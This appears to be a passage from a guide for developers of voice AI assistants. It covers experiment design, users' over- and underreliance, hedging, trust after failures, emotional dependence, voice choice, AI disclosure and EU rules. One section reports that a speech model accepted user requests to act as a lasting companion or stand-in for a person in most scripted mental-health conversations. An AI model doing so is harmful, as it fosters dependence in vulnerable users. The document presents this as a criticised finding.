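Asking for people's opinions beforehand greatly reduces the number of people needed. Most of the variation in final opinions comes from what people already thought, and the analysis can remove that part. If opinions before and after have a correlation of r, the number needed falls from n to n(1 − r²). In the feminism experiment's control group, r was 0.94, which would reduce the number from 1,940 to about 225.

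That figure is too optimistic for comparing speech with text, because everyone in such a test has a persuasive conversation. People respond to one by different amounts, which weakens the correlation. The standard deviations that Frantzi and colleagues report imply these values:

| Group in the feminism experiment | Correlation before and after | People needed per condition |
|---|---|---|
| No conversation | 0.94 | 225 |
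| "Too far" | 0.92 | 300 |
| No assigned position | 0.86 | 505 |
| "Not far enough" | 0.77 | 790 |

The cautious choice is 790, since the most persuasive conversation had the lowest correlation. The same formula helps explain why the product experiments disagree. If the 450 people in the 2022 experiment were split evenly between its three assistants and gave their opinions only at the end, it had 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.32 standard deviations. For the 212 people in the camera experiment, that difference is about 0.47. Both experiments would usually miss a difference of 0.09, and a small experiment that finds a significant effect tends to overstate it.

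Dropouts raise the required number of participants again. Frantzi and colleagues lost 29% of the people who had passed their first attention check, and many apparently left because of technical trouble. At that rate, a developer has to start with about 1,100 people per condition to finish with 790. Microphone trouble affects only the spoken condition, so the people left in it might be younger or better with computers than those who typed. Everyone, including those later assigned to type, should therefore pass a microphone check before random assignment.

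The model should argue one side of the issue for half the people in each condition and the other side for the rest. The analysis then measures how far people's opinions move towards the side the model argued, so any general effect of discussing the subject, such as the drift in the feminism control group, cancels out. The spoken and typed versions need the same instructions and background model, as in the paired safety test, and also the same limit on reply length.

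The developer also has to decide what counts as persuasion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared 15 combinations of model and conversation style in text, and found no correlation between how much each changed people's attitudes and how much it changed their behaviour. Giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing their attitudes and the worst for getting them to sign a petition. A bank that wants to know whether its assistant's voice sells more loans should count applications, and ask customers a month later whether they still want the loans.

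## Measuring and correcting users' trust

A user who asks an assistant about the terms of a loan may accept a wrong answer, which is called overreliance, or reject a right one, which is called underreliance. Trust calibration is the match between how much users rely on an assistant and how often it is right. If users already accept most of the assistant's mistakes, raising their trust makes their calibration worse.

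### Counting both kinds of mistake

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and users accept 76 of the right answers and 15 of the 20 wrong ones. The developer then has the assistant warn users aloud when an answer is doubtful. On another 100 answers, again with 80 right, users accept 70 of the right answers and 6 of the wrong ones.

| | No warning | Spoken warning |
|---|---|---|
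| Overreliance | 15 of 20 (75%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Underreliance | 4 of 80 (5%) | 10 of 80 (12.5%) |
| Total cost | 79 | 40 |

The last row is calculated as if accepting a wrong answer were five times as bad as rejecting a right one, so the totals are 15 × 5 + 4 and 6 × 5 + 10. The warning prevents nine wrong acceptances and causes six needless rejections, so it is worth having unless a needless rejection is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrong acceptance.

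The result also depends on how often the assistant is right. If only 2 answers in 100 were wrong and the warning had the same effect on both rates, it would prevent about one wrong acceptance and cause about seven needless rejections. The total cost would rise from 12.4 to about 15.3. With these numbers, the warning lowers the total cost only if more than about 3% of answers are wrong, so a warning that helped users of an old model could harm users of a more accurate one.

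The share of correct decisions alone may not show whether people trust the right advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested people with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, and varied how much explanation came with it. Correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the least explanation to 66.9% with the most, but people did not get better at telling right advice from wrong. Across all versions, they rejected 28% of the right advice and accepted 61% of the wrong advice. If they had accepted all of it, 75% of their decisions would have been correct.

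A better summary is the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted. In that study, this difference was only 11 percentage points. In the example above, the warning raises it from 20 points to 57.5, so the warning helps users tell right answers from wrong ones.

An accurate assistant makes few mistakes, so a developer has to plant some to measure overreliance. If 5% of answers are wrong, 400 ordinary answers contain only about 20 mistakes. In two of the experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who didn't learn the true answers showed no significant adjustment to how good the AI was. This suggests that planting many more mistakes, which could make participants unusually suspicious, is less of a problem than it seems. The developer should therefore withhold the true answers until the end, then tell participants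 which of the assistant's answers were false.

### What a trust questionnaire misses

A trust questionnaire is much easier to run than a test of this kind, but it can miss changes in how often people notice errors. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) had 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about an image. Many of the explanations contained a planted error. When the wording was confident ("it is evident that"), the odds that a reader reported an error were about 40% lower than with neutral wording. Stated trust hardly changed, so a questionnaire alone would have missed this effect.

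This study used text and dealt with moral judgments, which have no agreed right answer, so the figures may not carry over to spoken answers about facts. People noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details but only 39% of missing steps. Someone listening to an answer about a loan would probably find a missing fee no easier to notice.

The evidence conflicts on whether people who trust a chatbot less check it more. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 frequent users of text chatbots and found a correlation of 0.01 between trust and checking. The survey had only one question about each, and people may not remember accurately how often they check.

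*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a browser extension to log the pages that 199 participants opened while answering six questions with help from a text chatbot. People who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to open an ordinary website. The logs are better evidence than participants' memories of what they checked, but the study asked about trust after the task, so some people may have reported high trust because they had just accepted everything the chatbot told them.

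Even a trust score that predicts behaviour doesn't measure whether the trust is deserved. In the same experiment, people who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

A voice assistant produces no log of clicks, and *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search* (2024) points out that audio-only search offers few visible signs of whether a user has understood or is paying attention. Users reveal some trouble by repeating themselves, rephrasing or raising their voices. Their speech may also contain clues about trust. *Detecting Distrust Towards the Skills of a Virtual Assistant Using Speech* (2020) reports that a program could tell from a user's speech, with up to 76% accuracy, whether she was talking to a reliable or an unreliable assistant. That might help a developer spot a general loss of trust,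 but it doesn't show which answers the user accepted. A more direct method is to let study participants choose, after each answer, whether to act on it or look it up.

### Why mistakes are harder to catch by ear

A search page shows several results at once, each with its source, so the reader can compare them. A voice assistant usually gives one answer, and naming even a single source takes a few seconds.

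Spoken answers can also lack the signs of doubt that people give one another. *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives* (2024) describes research in which people answering trivia questions took longer to reply, stumbled more and used more rising intonation when they felt unsure. *From Delays to Densities* (2024) reviews earlier work which found that speakers seem more confident when they talk faster, louder and at a lower pitch, with fewer pauses, and that these cues have the same effect in synthetic speech. A synthesiser that reads guesses and facts equally smoothly therefore makes both sound certain.

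In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024) tested whether listeners miss mistakes that readers catch. Across two experiments, 1,222 people rated the credibility of short passages on general knowledge. Half of each person's passages contained factual mistakes or contradicted themselves. Some people heard the passages from a voice assistant, some watched a chatbot type them out, and others read the same information on an encyclopedia page.

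In both experiments, listeners' ratings distinguished accurate passages from faulty ones less well than the ratings of people who read the encyclopedia page. Listeners found the passages harder to follow and less enjoyable, but rated them more credible. They reported about as much mental effort as readers did, so lack of effort doesn't explain the difference.

In the first experiment, people were better at judging the typed chatbot's passages than spoken ones. In the second, they were no better, and they did worse than with the encyclopedia page. Part of the problem may therefore come from the conversational format rather than from sound. All these effects were small, and participants only listened or read, without asking questions or acting on the answers.

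*Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (González, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) measured how well people decided whether to accept a system's answers to real Google queries. Half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one. When the system supported its answer with a Wikipedia passage, people who read the passage made the right decision 77.6% of the time, compared with 70.4% for those who heard it. The spoken version lasted 30 to 40 seconds, and nearly 65% of listeners called it too long. More than 85% of readers thought the same passage was the right length.

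### Confident wording and a warm manner

An assistant's wording also affects how much users rely on it, but most of the evidence comes from text. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited bilingual speakers of English and French, German or Japanese. They showed participants difficult geography questions with only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...". Participants then chose whether to rely on the AI's answer or look it up themselves, so only the wording could influence their choice.

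In a separate test, the researchers measured how often confident answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o were wrong. Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that a user would accept a wrong answer when the model sounds confident.

| Language | People relied on confident wording | Confident answers that were wrong | Risk of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
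| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The risk in Japanese was about one and a half times the risk in English, even though GPT-4o hedged most in Japanese. The same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese than in English. This may be because speakers also hedge to be polite, especially to someone of higher status, as *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) notes. Where people expect a polite "I think", it is a poor warning that an answer may be wrong. Deleting words such as "definitely" doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to rely even more on a plain statement.

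The last column combines reliance on geography questions with error rates on exam questions, and GPT-4o is now old, so the exact risks don't apply to current assistants. Spoken hedges may work differently from written ones, since a speaker can stress "think" or hurry over it. A developer who translates a spoken warning should test it again in each language.

Yazan and colleagues also tested the effect of warmth in their experiment. The warm version of their chatbot opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and offered to discuss the topic further. The neutral version gave the same information without these additions. Warmth had no detectable effect on checking, which depended mostly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 opened none for any question.

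When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people chose its answer, which the researchers describe as an indirect route to overreliance. But the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The simplest reading is that warmth makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it is right or wrong. Warmth did not significantly reduce people's accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong.

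Opening ordinary websites did not make people more accurate, but the researchers had chosen wrong answers that often appear in search results, so someone who checked could easily find the same mistake.

The size of the effect may not carry over to voice, because emojis have no spoken equivalent and a warm voice conveys friendliness through tone as well as words. The checking figures may also be too optimistic for voice, because participants sat at a computer with a search button on every page, while someone cooking or driving has to stop to check.

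### What failures do to trust

Before assistants used large language models, their failures were more obvious. For *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures* (2023), Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues interviewed 12 people and collected 199 examples of failures from users of assistants such as Alexa and Siri. They then asked 268 other people to imagine 12 kinds of failure. After each one, participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were in the assistant's ability and how confident they were that its designers meant it to satisfy users' commands. The table shows seven of the 12 kinds of failure.

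| Failure | Confidence in ability | Confidence in its purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps listening after the user has finished | 38.5 | 47.0 |
| Doesn't respond when called | 41.2 | 47.1 |
| Mishears words | 42.3 | 51.0 |
| Gives wrong information | 44.0 | 54.3 |
| Cuts the user off | 48.7 | 58.1 |
| Activates when nobody called it | 57.9 | 64.2 |
| Picks the wrong meaning of an ambiguous request | 62.6 | 67.9 |

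Failures that wasted people's time lowered these two ratings the most. People were more forgiving when a request was ambiguous, because they tended to blame themselves. A third rating, confidence that the assistant would not cause harm, was lowest when the assistant gave wrong information.

The amount of trust a failure destroys is a poor guide to which failures a developer should fix first. In the survey, accidental activation was among the failures that damaged trust least, but it can start an action that nobody requested. Wrong information can reduce trust only if the user discovers it. One user was told that a Taco Bell was open until 1 a.m., drove there, and only then learned that it closed at 11:30 p.m. Survey participants knew that every example was a failure, so their ratings don't show what happens after a mistake nobody notices.

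After a failure, most of the interviewees stopped using the assistant for the task that had gone wrong, kept using it for easy things such as music, and later tried the task again. One person whose assistant had picked the wrong contact went into the contact list and pressed the button by hand the next couple of times. In the survey, people who imagined a failure trusted the assistant less for tasks with higher stakes, with average ratings of 3.29 out of 5 for playing a song, 2.34 for texting a colleague and 1.56 for transferring money. The survey did not measure trust before the imagined failures, so some of the reluctance about money was probably there already.

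*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study of 192 users of language models, also found that people adjust their trust to the context after meeting invented answers, though this was again a study of text. To adjust in this way, people first have to discover that an answer was invented. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants trusted language models highly from the start, even if they had never used one, and had to see the true answers before they relied less on a bad model. Reliance fell to a level not significantly above chance only when people had been very confident in their own answer and learned that the AI was consistently unhelpful.

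A user may never learn that an assistant's fluent answer about her pension was wrong. This problem differs from the one Baughan and colleagues studied, because users notice at once when an assistant fails at a task such as setting a timer.

### Comparing remedies

The best direct evidence on spoken remedies is still the experiment by González and colleagues, which had 75 people in each condition, although the system they tested is far out of date.

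| What people received | Right decisions | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer alone | 57.2% | – |
| Spoken answer and confidence, such as "37 percent" | 68.1% | 40% |
| The same, plus a source and one sentence of evidence | 75.6% | 34% |
| The same, but with a whole passage of evidence | 70.4% | – |
| Answer, confidence, source and whole passage on a screen | 77.6% | 30% |

Adding one sentence of evidence reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Since half the answers were right, the figures imply that underreliance was about 24% with the confidence figure alone and 15% with the sentence as well. A general warning usually reduces one mistake but increases the other. The sentence did better because it gave people something to judge the answer by. It also took time, since the spoken response lasted about 15 seconds.

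The experiment always presented the source with evidence and a confidence figure, so it doesn't show that naming a source is enough. The researchers also removed questions where the answer was right but the evidence didn't support it, which made the evidence look more useful than it would be in practice.

Real evidence can also mislead users. When asked for the patron saint of adoptive parents, the system answered Saint Anthony of Padua, with 37% confidence, and read out a sentence saying that he was a Portuguese priest. The sentence had nothing to do with adoption, but many people accepted the answer. Plausible but irrelevant evidence accounted for 60–65% of the errors people made when given explanations. Developers should check that the sentence answers the question before the assistant reads it out.

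Users' opinions were little help in choosing between these remedies. At least 80% of people found each kind of support helpful, and the figures for most kinds were almost the same. Half of those who got only the answer also called it helpful, although they did little better than chance.

**Hedging doubtful answers.** A spoken hedge such as "I'm not certain, but" takes a second, and its value depends on whether it accompanies the answers that are doubtful. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers first hedged only statements they knew to be wrong. Acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of correct ones hardly changed.

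The AI then chose which statements to hedge, and it hedged 29 wrong ones and 13 right ones. Acceptance of the hedged statements fell from 57% to 41% for the wrong ones, which could be due to chance, and from 87% to 49% for the right ones. Allowing for the number of statements, people rejected about one more right statement for each additional wrong one they rejected. Hedging would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong statement were five times as harmful as rejecting a right one, but not if the two were equally harmful. Acceptance of wrong statements that the AI didn't hedge rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. People may take the absence of a warning as reassurance.

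A hedge is more useful if it tells the user whether the assistant may have misheard the question or may not know the answer. In one failure that Baughan and colleagues collected, a user asked for the temperature in Murrieta, California, and the assistant replied with the temperature in Marietta, Georgia. Because the reply named the town, the user could hear what had gone wrong. A reply of just "It's 65 degrees" would have hidden the mistake. Repeating the important detail in the answer takes almost no extra time, and it works even when the recogniser assigns high confidence to the wrong words.

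**Sounding doubtful.** In the experiment by González and colleagues, about half the people who heard only an answer said they would like the voice to change with the system's certainty. This is hard to do well. In *Voicing Uncertainty* (2024), Stokes, Sanker and colleagues asked 218 people to decide from temperature forecasts whether to salt icy roads. Salting cost $1,000 from a fictional budget, and a freezing night on unsalted roads cost $3,000, so salting was worthwhile if the chance of freezing was at least one in three.

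The synthetic voices spoke hedges such as "could potentially" at 65% of normal speed and at a slightly lower pitch. Spoken forecasts still led people to take more risks, but people did not rate them as more trustworthy, so a trust questionnaire would again have missed the change in behaviour. Every voice in the main experiment used these adjustments, so the study can't separate their effect from the effect of speech itself. The lower pitch may have worked against the slower pace, since a lower voice tends to sound more confident.

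It is safer for a voice assistant to express doubt in words than by pausing, because listeners can interpret a pause in different ways. Pauses usually make a speaker seem less sure, but participants in *Hear You in Silence* (2026) took a conversational agent's pauses as a sign that it was thinking seriously about their problem. One found its advice more convincing than a quick reply would have been.

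Changing the sound may work better for the narrower purpose of revealing recognition errors. *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (2024) describes a system that played back what the recogniser had transcribed and altered the playback according to the recogniser's confidence. The results suggest that this can help people notice errors without looking at a screen. The method will fail when the confidence score is wrong, as often happens in heavy noise.

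The comparison of spoken and written passages supports sending long evidence to a screen. The spoken answer can then stay short, and the user can open the source. Like on-screen confirmations, this does not help drivers or people on ordinary telephones. None of these experiments measured how many other users would open the text.

**Prompting a check.** Some users won't check an answer even when they can. Almost a third of the participants in the fact-checking experiment never opened an ordinary website, although every question came with a search button. A spoken "you may want to check this" might persuade some of them to check, but the experiment didn't test such prompts. If the assistant said it after every answer, users would probably learn to ignore it, as they do with too many requests for confirmation. The assistant could instead consult a second source itself and tell the user when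 the two disagree. When González and colleagues gave people evidence, between 20% and 45% of them asked for more than one source.

When an assistant corrects an error, it gives the user the evidence she needs to adjust her trust. Baughan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people thought an assistant more intelligent and likeable if it accepted blame and apologised than if it shifted blame. In another, assistants that corrected their own mistakes made a much better impression, but those that made needless corrections made a worse one.

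Those results concern what people thought of the assistant, so they don't show whether an apology improves how people rely on it. An apology could make matters worse by restoring a user's trust without making later answers more accurate. The assistant should say which answer was wrong, give the right one, and say whether the same problem could affect other answers. This is difficult because the assistant must first find out that an answer was wrong, then reach a user who may have already hung up.

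### When users give up

Underreliance, as measured above, counts only the answers that users receive and reject, so it leaves out users who have stopped asking. An assistant could have an underreliance of only 5% among its remaining users because everyone it mishears has gone back to typing.

One person Baughan and colleagues interviewed had never gotten the assistant to play a song in Spanish or French, and concluded that it had "no ability to understand me in a different language". People tended to forgive an occasional misheard name but gave up on a whole language after failures like these.

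Older adults in the home study by Mahmood and colleagues usually noticed when the assistant failed. They reacted to about 80% of failures, either by saying something or by trying to fix the problem. But they resolved only 31.8% of speech recognition errors, and a smaller share of the assistant's other errors. A warning that the assistant might be wrong would add little for these users, who needed a way to correct its errors.

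Unequal error rates can lead to even more unequal rates of giving up. Suppose users abandon a task after two failed attempts, and failures are independent. A group whose attempts fail 5% of the time would abandon 0.25% of tasks, while a group whose attempts fail 20% of the time would abandon 4%. The second group's error rate is four times as high, but it gives up 16 times as often. In practice, a recogniser that mishears a name once will often mishear it again, so both groups would give up more often than in this example.

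Spoken warnings could widen the gap between accent groups. If a recogniser assigns lower confidence to speech with an unfamiliar accent, the assistant will hedge more often with those speakers, even when its answers are right. Developers should therefore measure overreliance and underreliance separately for each group.

The developer can detect whether users stop asking after a failure by comparing how many try the same kind of task again within a month with how many similar users do so after a success. After a second failure, offering another way to finish the task, such as choosing a name from a list on a screen, may keep some people from giving up.

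Some users are right to stop using an assistant, such as someone whose speech impairment causes it to fail half of her requests. Reassuring her would only lead her to rely on something that doesn't work for her, so the developer has to fix the recogniser first.

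## Choosing a voice, disclosing the machine and checking for dependence

A developer who can't retrain a recogniser can still change an assistant's voice with a single setting. The voice affects what users believe about the assistant before it answers anything. It may also affect how long they talk to it and whether they talk less to other people as a result.

### What people infer from a voice

People learn to listen and speak from other people, before they learn to read. *How far should we trust the voice of AI?* (LSE, 2025) describes research by Anuschka Schmitt, who studies information systems at the London School of Economics, on how these habits carry over to machines. She explains this by stimulus generalisation, the tendency to respond to something new as one has learned to respond to something similar. A synthetic voice with human pitch, rhythm and pauses brings out habits people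 formed in human conversation, even if they know they are talking to a machine.

Schmitt calls the result agency attribution, meaning that people treat the machine as an independent agent. A user might overestimate the assistant's intelligence, or believe that it has its own intentions or cares about her. Based on her team's review of earlier research and real products, Schmitt concludes that the more lifelike the voice, the more people overestimate what the system can do. The LSE account gives no figure for the size of the effect, so developers can't use it to estimate how much a flatter voice would help.

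People who judge an assistant's competence by its voice could be badly wrong, because the same model can do worse in speech than in text. *Probing Warmth-Mediated Harm in Speech-Enabled LLMs for Mental-Health Conversations* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-Realtime on 500 medical exam questions, both spoken and written. The model's accuracy was several percentage points lower on the spoken questions.

The same paper tested whether speech makes a model act more like a companion. It used 38 scripted seven-turn mental-health conversations in which the user later asked the model to be a lasting presence or to stand in for a person in her life. The model accepted in 58% of the audio conversations and 63% of the text ones, a difference of about two scripts. Speech did not make the model's words more intimate, so any extra impression of care would have to come from the sound of the voice, which the test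 didn't measure. Accepting more than half of such requests is a problem in both speech and text.

MSI's *How to Communicate With AI Agents*, a summary of marketing research, reports that people prefer to share information by voice with a human agent but by text with an AI agent, because they see text as a more authentic way for a machine to communicate. This fits the 2022 shopping experiment, in which a text assistant seemed more human than a spoken one.

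Users may also like hearing an assistant without wanting to speak to it. In *Embodied Empathy* (2026), 16 people tried a therapy app that could read its replies aloud and accept voice input. They liked the spoken replies but rated voice input as less intuitive and less helpful than typing. People nearby can also overhear a user talking about private matters. An assistant that accepts typing and answers in speech would suit some of these people better than a full voice conversation.

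### Four weeks of text and speech

The main experiment comparing the longer-term effects of text and voice is a randomised trial by MIT and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for five minutes a day for four weeks. They assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot.

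Questionnaires covered four outcomes: loneliness, socialising with real people, problematic use (such as compulsive use), and emotional dependence, which means needing the assistant for comfort or company so much that it harms the user.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, contained two findings that seem to conflict. Voice users did better than text users when the analysis held time spent constant. But with longer use, the neutral voice went with less socialising and more problematic use. Both can be true if the difference between voice and text depends on how long people talk:

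voice score − text score = b + d × t

Here t is minutes of use a day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is −0.10 and d is 0.01 on a scale of problematic use. Voice users then score 0.05 lower than text users at five minutes a day, the same at ten minutes and 0.20 higher at thirty. If most people use the assistant for about five minutes a day, a comparison at typical use favours voice, even though the heaviest voice users do worse than text users who spend as long.

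Neither finding establishes that the voice caused the difference. The researchers randomised the voice but not how long people talked, and people who were already lonely may have chosen to talk longer. A pleasant voice could also do harm by keeping people talking longer, and an analysis that holds time constant would miss that harm. The differences were also small and self-reported.

Fang and colleagues later revised the paper and now report no significant effects from the assigned conditions. This is the result to use because it relies on the random assignment. Developers shouldn't cite the trial as evidence that voice protects users from loneliness, or that a neutral voice is worse than an engaging one.

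The trial could still have missed a small effect. If each of the three modes had 327 people, the formula from the persuasion experiments gives 80% power to detect a difference of 0.22 standard deviations between any two modes. If starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.8, the analysis could detect a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether all three modes made people lonelier or less lonely.

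People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition, and those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it were more dependent on it. The trial can't show whether heavy use caused these problems or people who already had problems used the chatbot more, but heavy users should be monitored in either case.

### What later studies add

The closest studies from 2026 help to show which outcomes matter, though they don't repeat the comparison between voice and text. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) returned to the same 981 people in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. Over the month, daily conversations shifted people's preferences for discussing personal issues from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

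They also ran two experiments in which people had a five-minute typed conversation with either a person or an AI about an emotional experience. People rated the AI's support as better than a human's only if they had asked for an AI. But talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one later, whether or not they had asked for one the first time. A loneliness questionnaire would not detect this change.

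Researchers can also measure an assistant's effect by taking it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 625 regular ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, using software that blocked more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group, and the two-week group saw people in person more often. Their emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly.

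The reported p-value of 0.028 implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.19 to −0.01, so the effect could be close to zero. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16. This result is less reliable because 76% of the two-week group but only 66% of the one-day group answered the follow-up survey. Participants also knew which group they were in, which can affect their answers about loneliness.

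Most of these people used ChatGPT for work and information rather than company. In 7.7% of the two-week group's written comments, people described turning to friends, family or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI. An assistant can therefore replace human contact without anyone becoming attached to it. The age of people's ChatGPT accounts predicted how much they benefited from the break, but the time they normally spent with AI each day didn't, so a developer who tracks only minutes of use could miss such an effect.

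Studies of companion apps, which are built for friendship or romance, give mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games. After 21 days, the 183 participants showed no overall difference in loneliness or social health, according to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year and found that sustained companionship predicted less human contact, which in turn predicted lower well-being. That study wasn't randomized, and only 439 of its 1,182 participants completed the second survey.

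Voice interfaces may help people who have little company. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older adults living alone, in which those who often used an AI smart speaker were less lonely two months later. But people who are already feeling better may also use a speaker more. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combines three randomised trials with 190 participants. On average, loneliness was lower with the agents, but the confidence interval ran from a huge reduction to a huge increase, so the trials don't show whether the agents help.

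### Choosing how it sounds

The trial found no significant difference between its two voices, so developers have to choose mostly on other grounds, such as whether users understand the voice and what it leads them to believe.

**Accent and gender.** A familiar accent is easier to follow, and some listeners need a slower or lower voice because of their hearing, so there is good reason to let users choose. The default voice also reflects the developer's assumptions. Schmitt notes that companies have tended to give male voices to security products and female voices to domestic assistants. Offering several voices and varying the default would avoid repeating that pattern. OpenAI warns that GPT-Live may have a non-native accent or gaps in fluency in some languages, so a developer should ask native speakers to listen before launch.

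An expressive voice makes a long answer easier to listen to, and stressing the right word can make the meaning clearer. But listeners can misread synthetic emotion. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A barrier or a booster?*, found that Mandarin speakers identified emotions more accurately and faster in human voices than in AI ones. A voice meant to sound concerned could sound alarmed to a caller waiting for test results. For an assistant that handles money or medicine, a clear and moderately expressive voice is a sensible start, though no trial has shown that it prevents dependence.

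It is easier to choose how expressive a voice should be by testing several levels than by comparing one warm voice with one cold one. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) tested several levels of a behaviour, how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user, over 20 daily sessions. The researchers fitted curves as well as straight lines to the results because a middle setting can have a larger effect than either extreme. A voice test needs at least three levels to detect such a peak.

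**Fillers and listening sounds.** When the assistant says an occasional "mhmm", the user knows that the line is still open and that she can carry on, but the sound is poor evidence that the assistant has understood her. A good compromise is to allow these sounds in casual conversation but not while the user is giving an amount, a name or a dose. The assistant should read those back instead.

**Session reminders.** A reminder that the assistant is a machine corrects a mistaken belief, while a suggestion to take a break is meant to change behaviour, so developers have to test them separately. Reminding people that the assistant is a machine probably won't prevent attachment, because people can respond socially to a voice even when they know what it is. Participants in the ChatGPT trial knew they were talking to a chatbot, and some still became dependent on it. A break reminder targets long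 sessions more directly, but it could annoy someone practising a language for an hour. It makes more sense to base it on long personal conversations than on time alone.

Children may find it harder than adults to remember that a friendly voice has no person behind it. This supports shorter default sessions, simpler explanations, and a ban on the assistant presenting itself as a child's best friend. Removing speech altogether would make the assistant harder to use for children who can't yet read. If a child says that somebody is hurting her, the assistant should direct her to an adult or a helpline before ending the session, even if that exceeds the time limit.

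### Can listeners tell?

A developer can't assume that callers will recognise a synthetic voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants thought a cloned voice and the real speaker were the same person about 80% of the time. They could tell whether a voice was AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Guessing would have given about 50% if half the voices were real. In other studies, short training in what to listen for helped modestly.

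In ordinary life, most of a listener's suspicions would be false alarms, as with distress detectors. If one call in ten comes from a machine, and she correctly identifies 60% of machines and 60% of people, only one in seven of the callers she suspects will be a machine.

*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) tested listeners on 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, and on average they did worse than chance. They often mistook AI voices for human ones and human recordings for AI. Many relied on hesitations, pauses, changes of tone and expressiveness, which speech synthesisers can now imitate. Developers add these same features to make assistants pleasant to talk to, so the more natural a voice sounds, the more users need a clear notice that it is AI.

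### Spoken notices and watermarks

The simplest notice is a sentence at the start of the call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant." It has to come before the caller shares anything private, and everyone who takes part has to hear it. If the caller hands the phone to her husband halfway through, he hasn't heard the notice, so the assistant should repeat it when it detects a new speaker.

OpenAI added SynthID, an audio watermark, to supported GPT-Live audio on 31 July 2026. A watermark is a pattern in the sound that software can detect but people normally can't hear. Anyone can submit a supported audio file to OpenAI's public verification tool, and developers can run the same check through its programming interface. The check could help a journalist who receives a suspicious recording or a bank investigating a disputed call.

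The watermark doesn't help a person on the phone recognise a synthetic voice. She can't hear it, her phone doesn't run the detector, and she may have given out her card number before anyone checks a recording. A missing watermark doesn't prove that the speaker was human either, because another company's synthesiser may not add one. OpenAI also restricts GPT-Live to preset voices and has safeguards against imitating real people. These measures reduce impersonation of particular people, but a caller can still mistake an unfamiliar preset voice for a human employee.

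### What the law requires

The European Union treats notices and watermarks as separate duties. Article 50 of its AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies that provide interactive AI systems to design them so that people learn they are dealing with AI by the time the interaction begins. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to do this by voice. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

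For telephone and voice services, the Commission recommends an explicit spoken statement at the start. A tone can support the statement but isn't enough on its own, and neither is a generic word such as "assistant", a line in the terms and conditions, or a watermark that people can't perceive. One prominent notice is usually enough. Reminders are probably needed with children and other vulnerable people, in sensitive areas such as health and financial advice, and where users may become emotionally attached. The assistant must also disclose that it is AI when someone asks or seems confused during the conversation.

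An assistant that phones a restaurant to book a table has to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. It therefore has to make disclosures to people who never chose to use it, as well as to its owner.

The Act makes an exception when it is obvious that the other party is a machine, but the Commission interprets this narrowly. The exception is more likely to apply if the voice sounds robotic than if it sounds human. A company can't rely on it if vulnerable people may find it less obvious that they are talking to a machine. A bank's telephone line almost certainly needs an announcement, but a talking oven may not, because the guidelines accept the exception for an AI feature that only helps to operate a household appliance.

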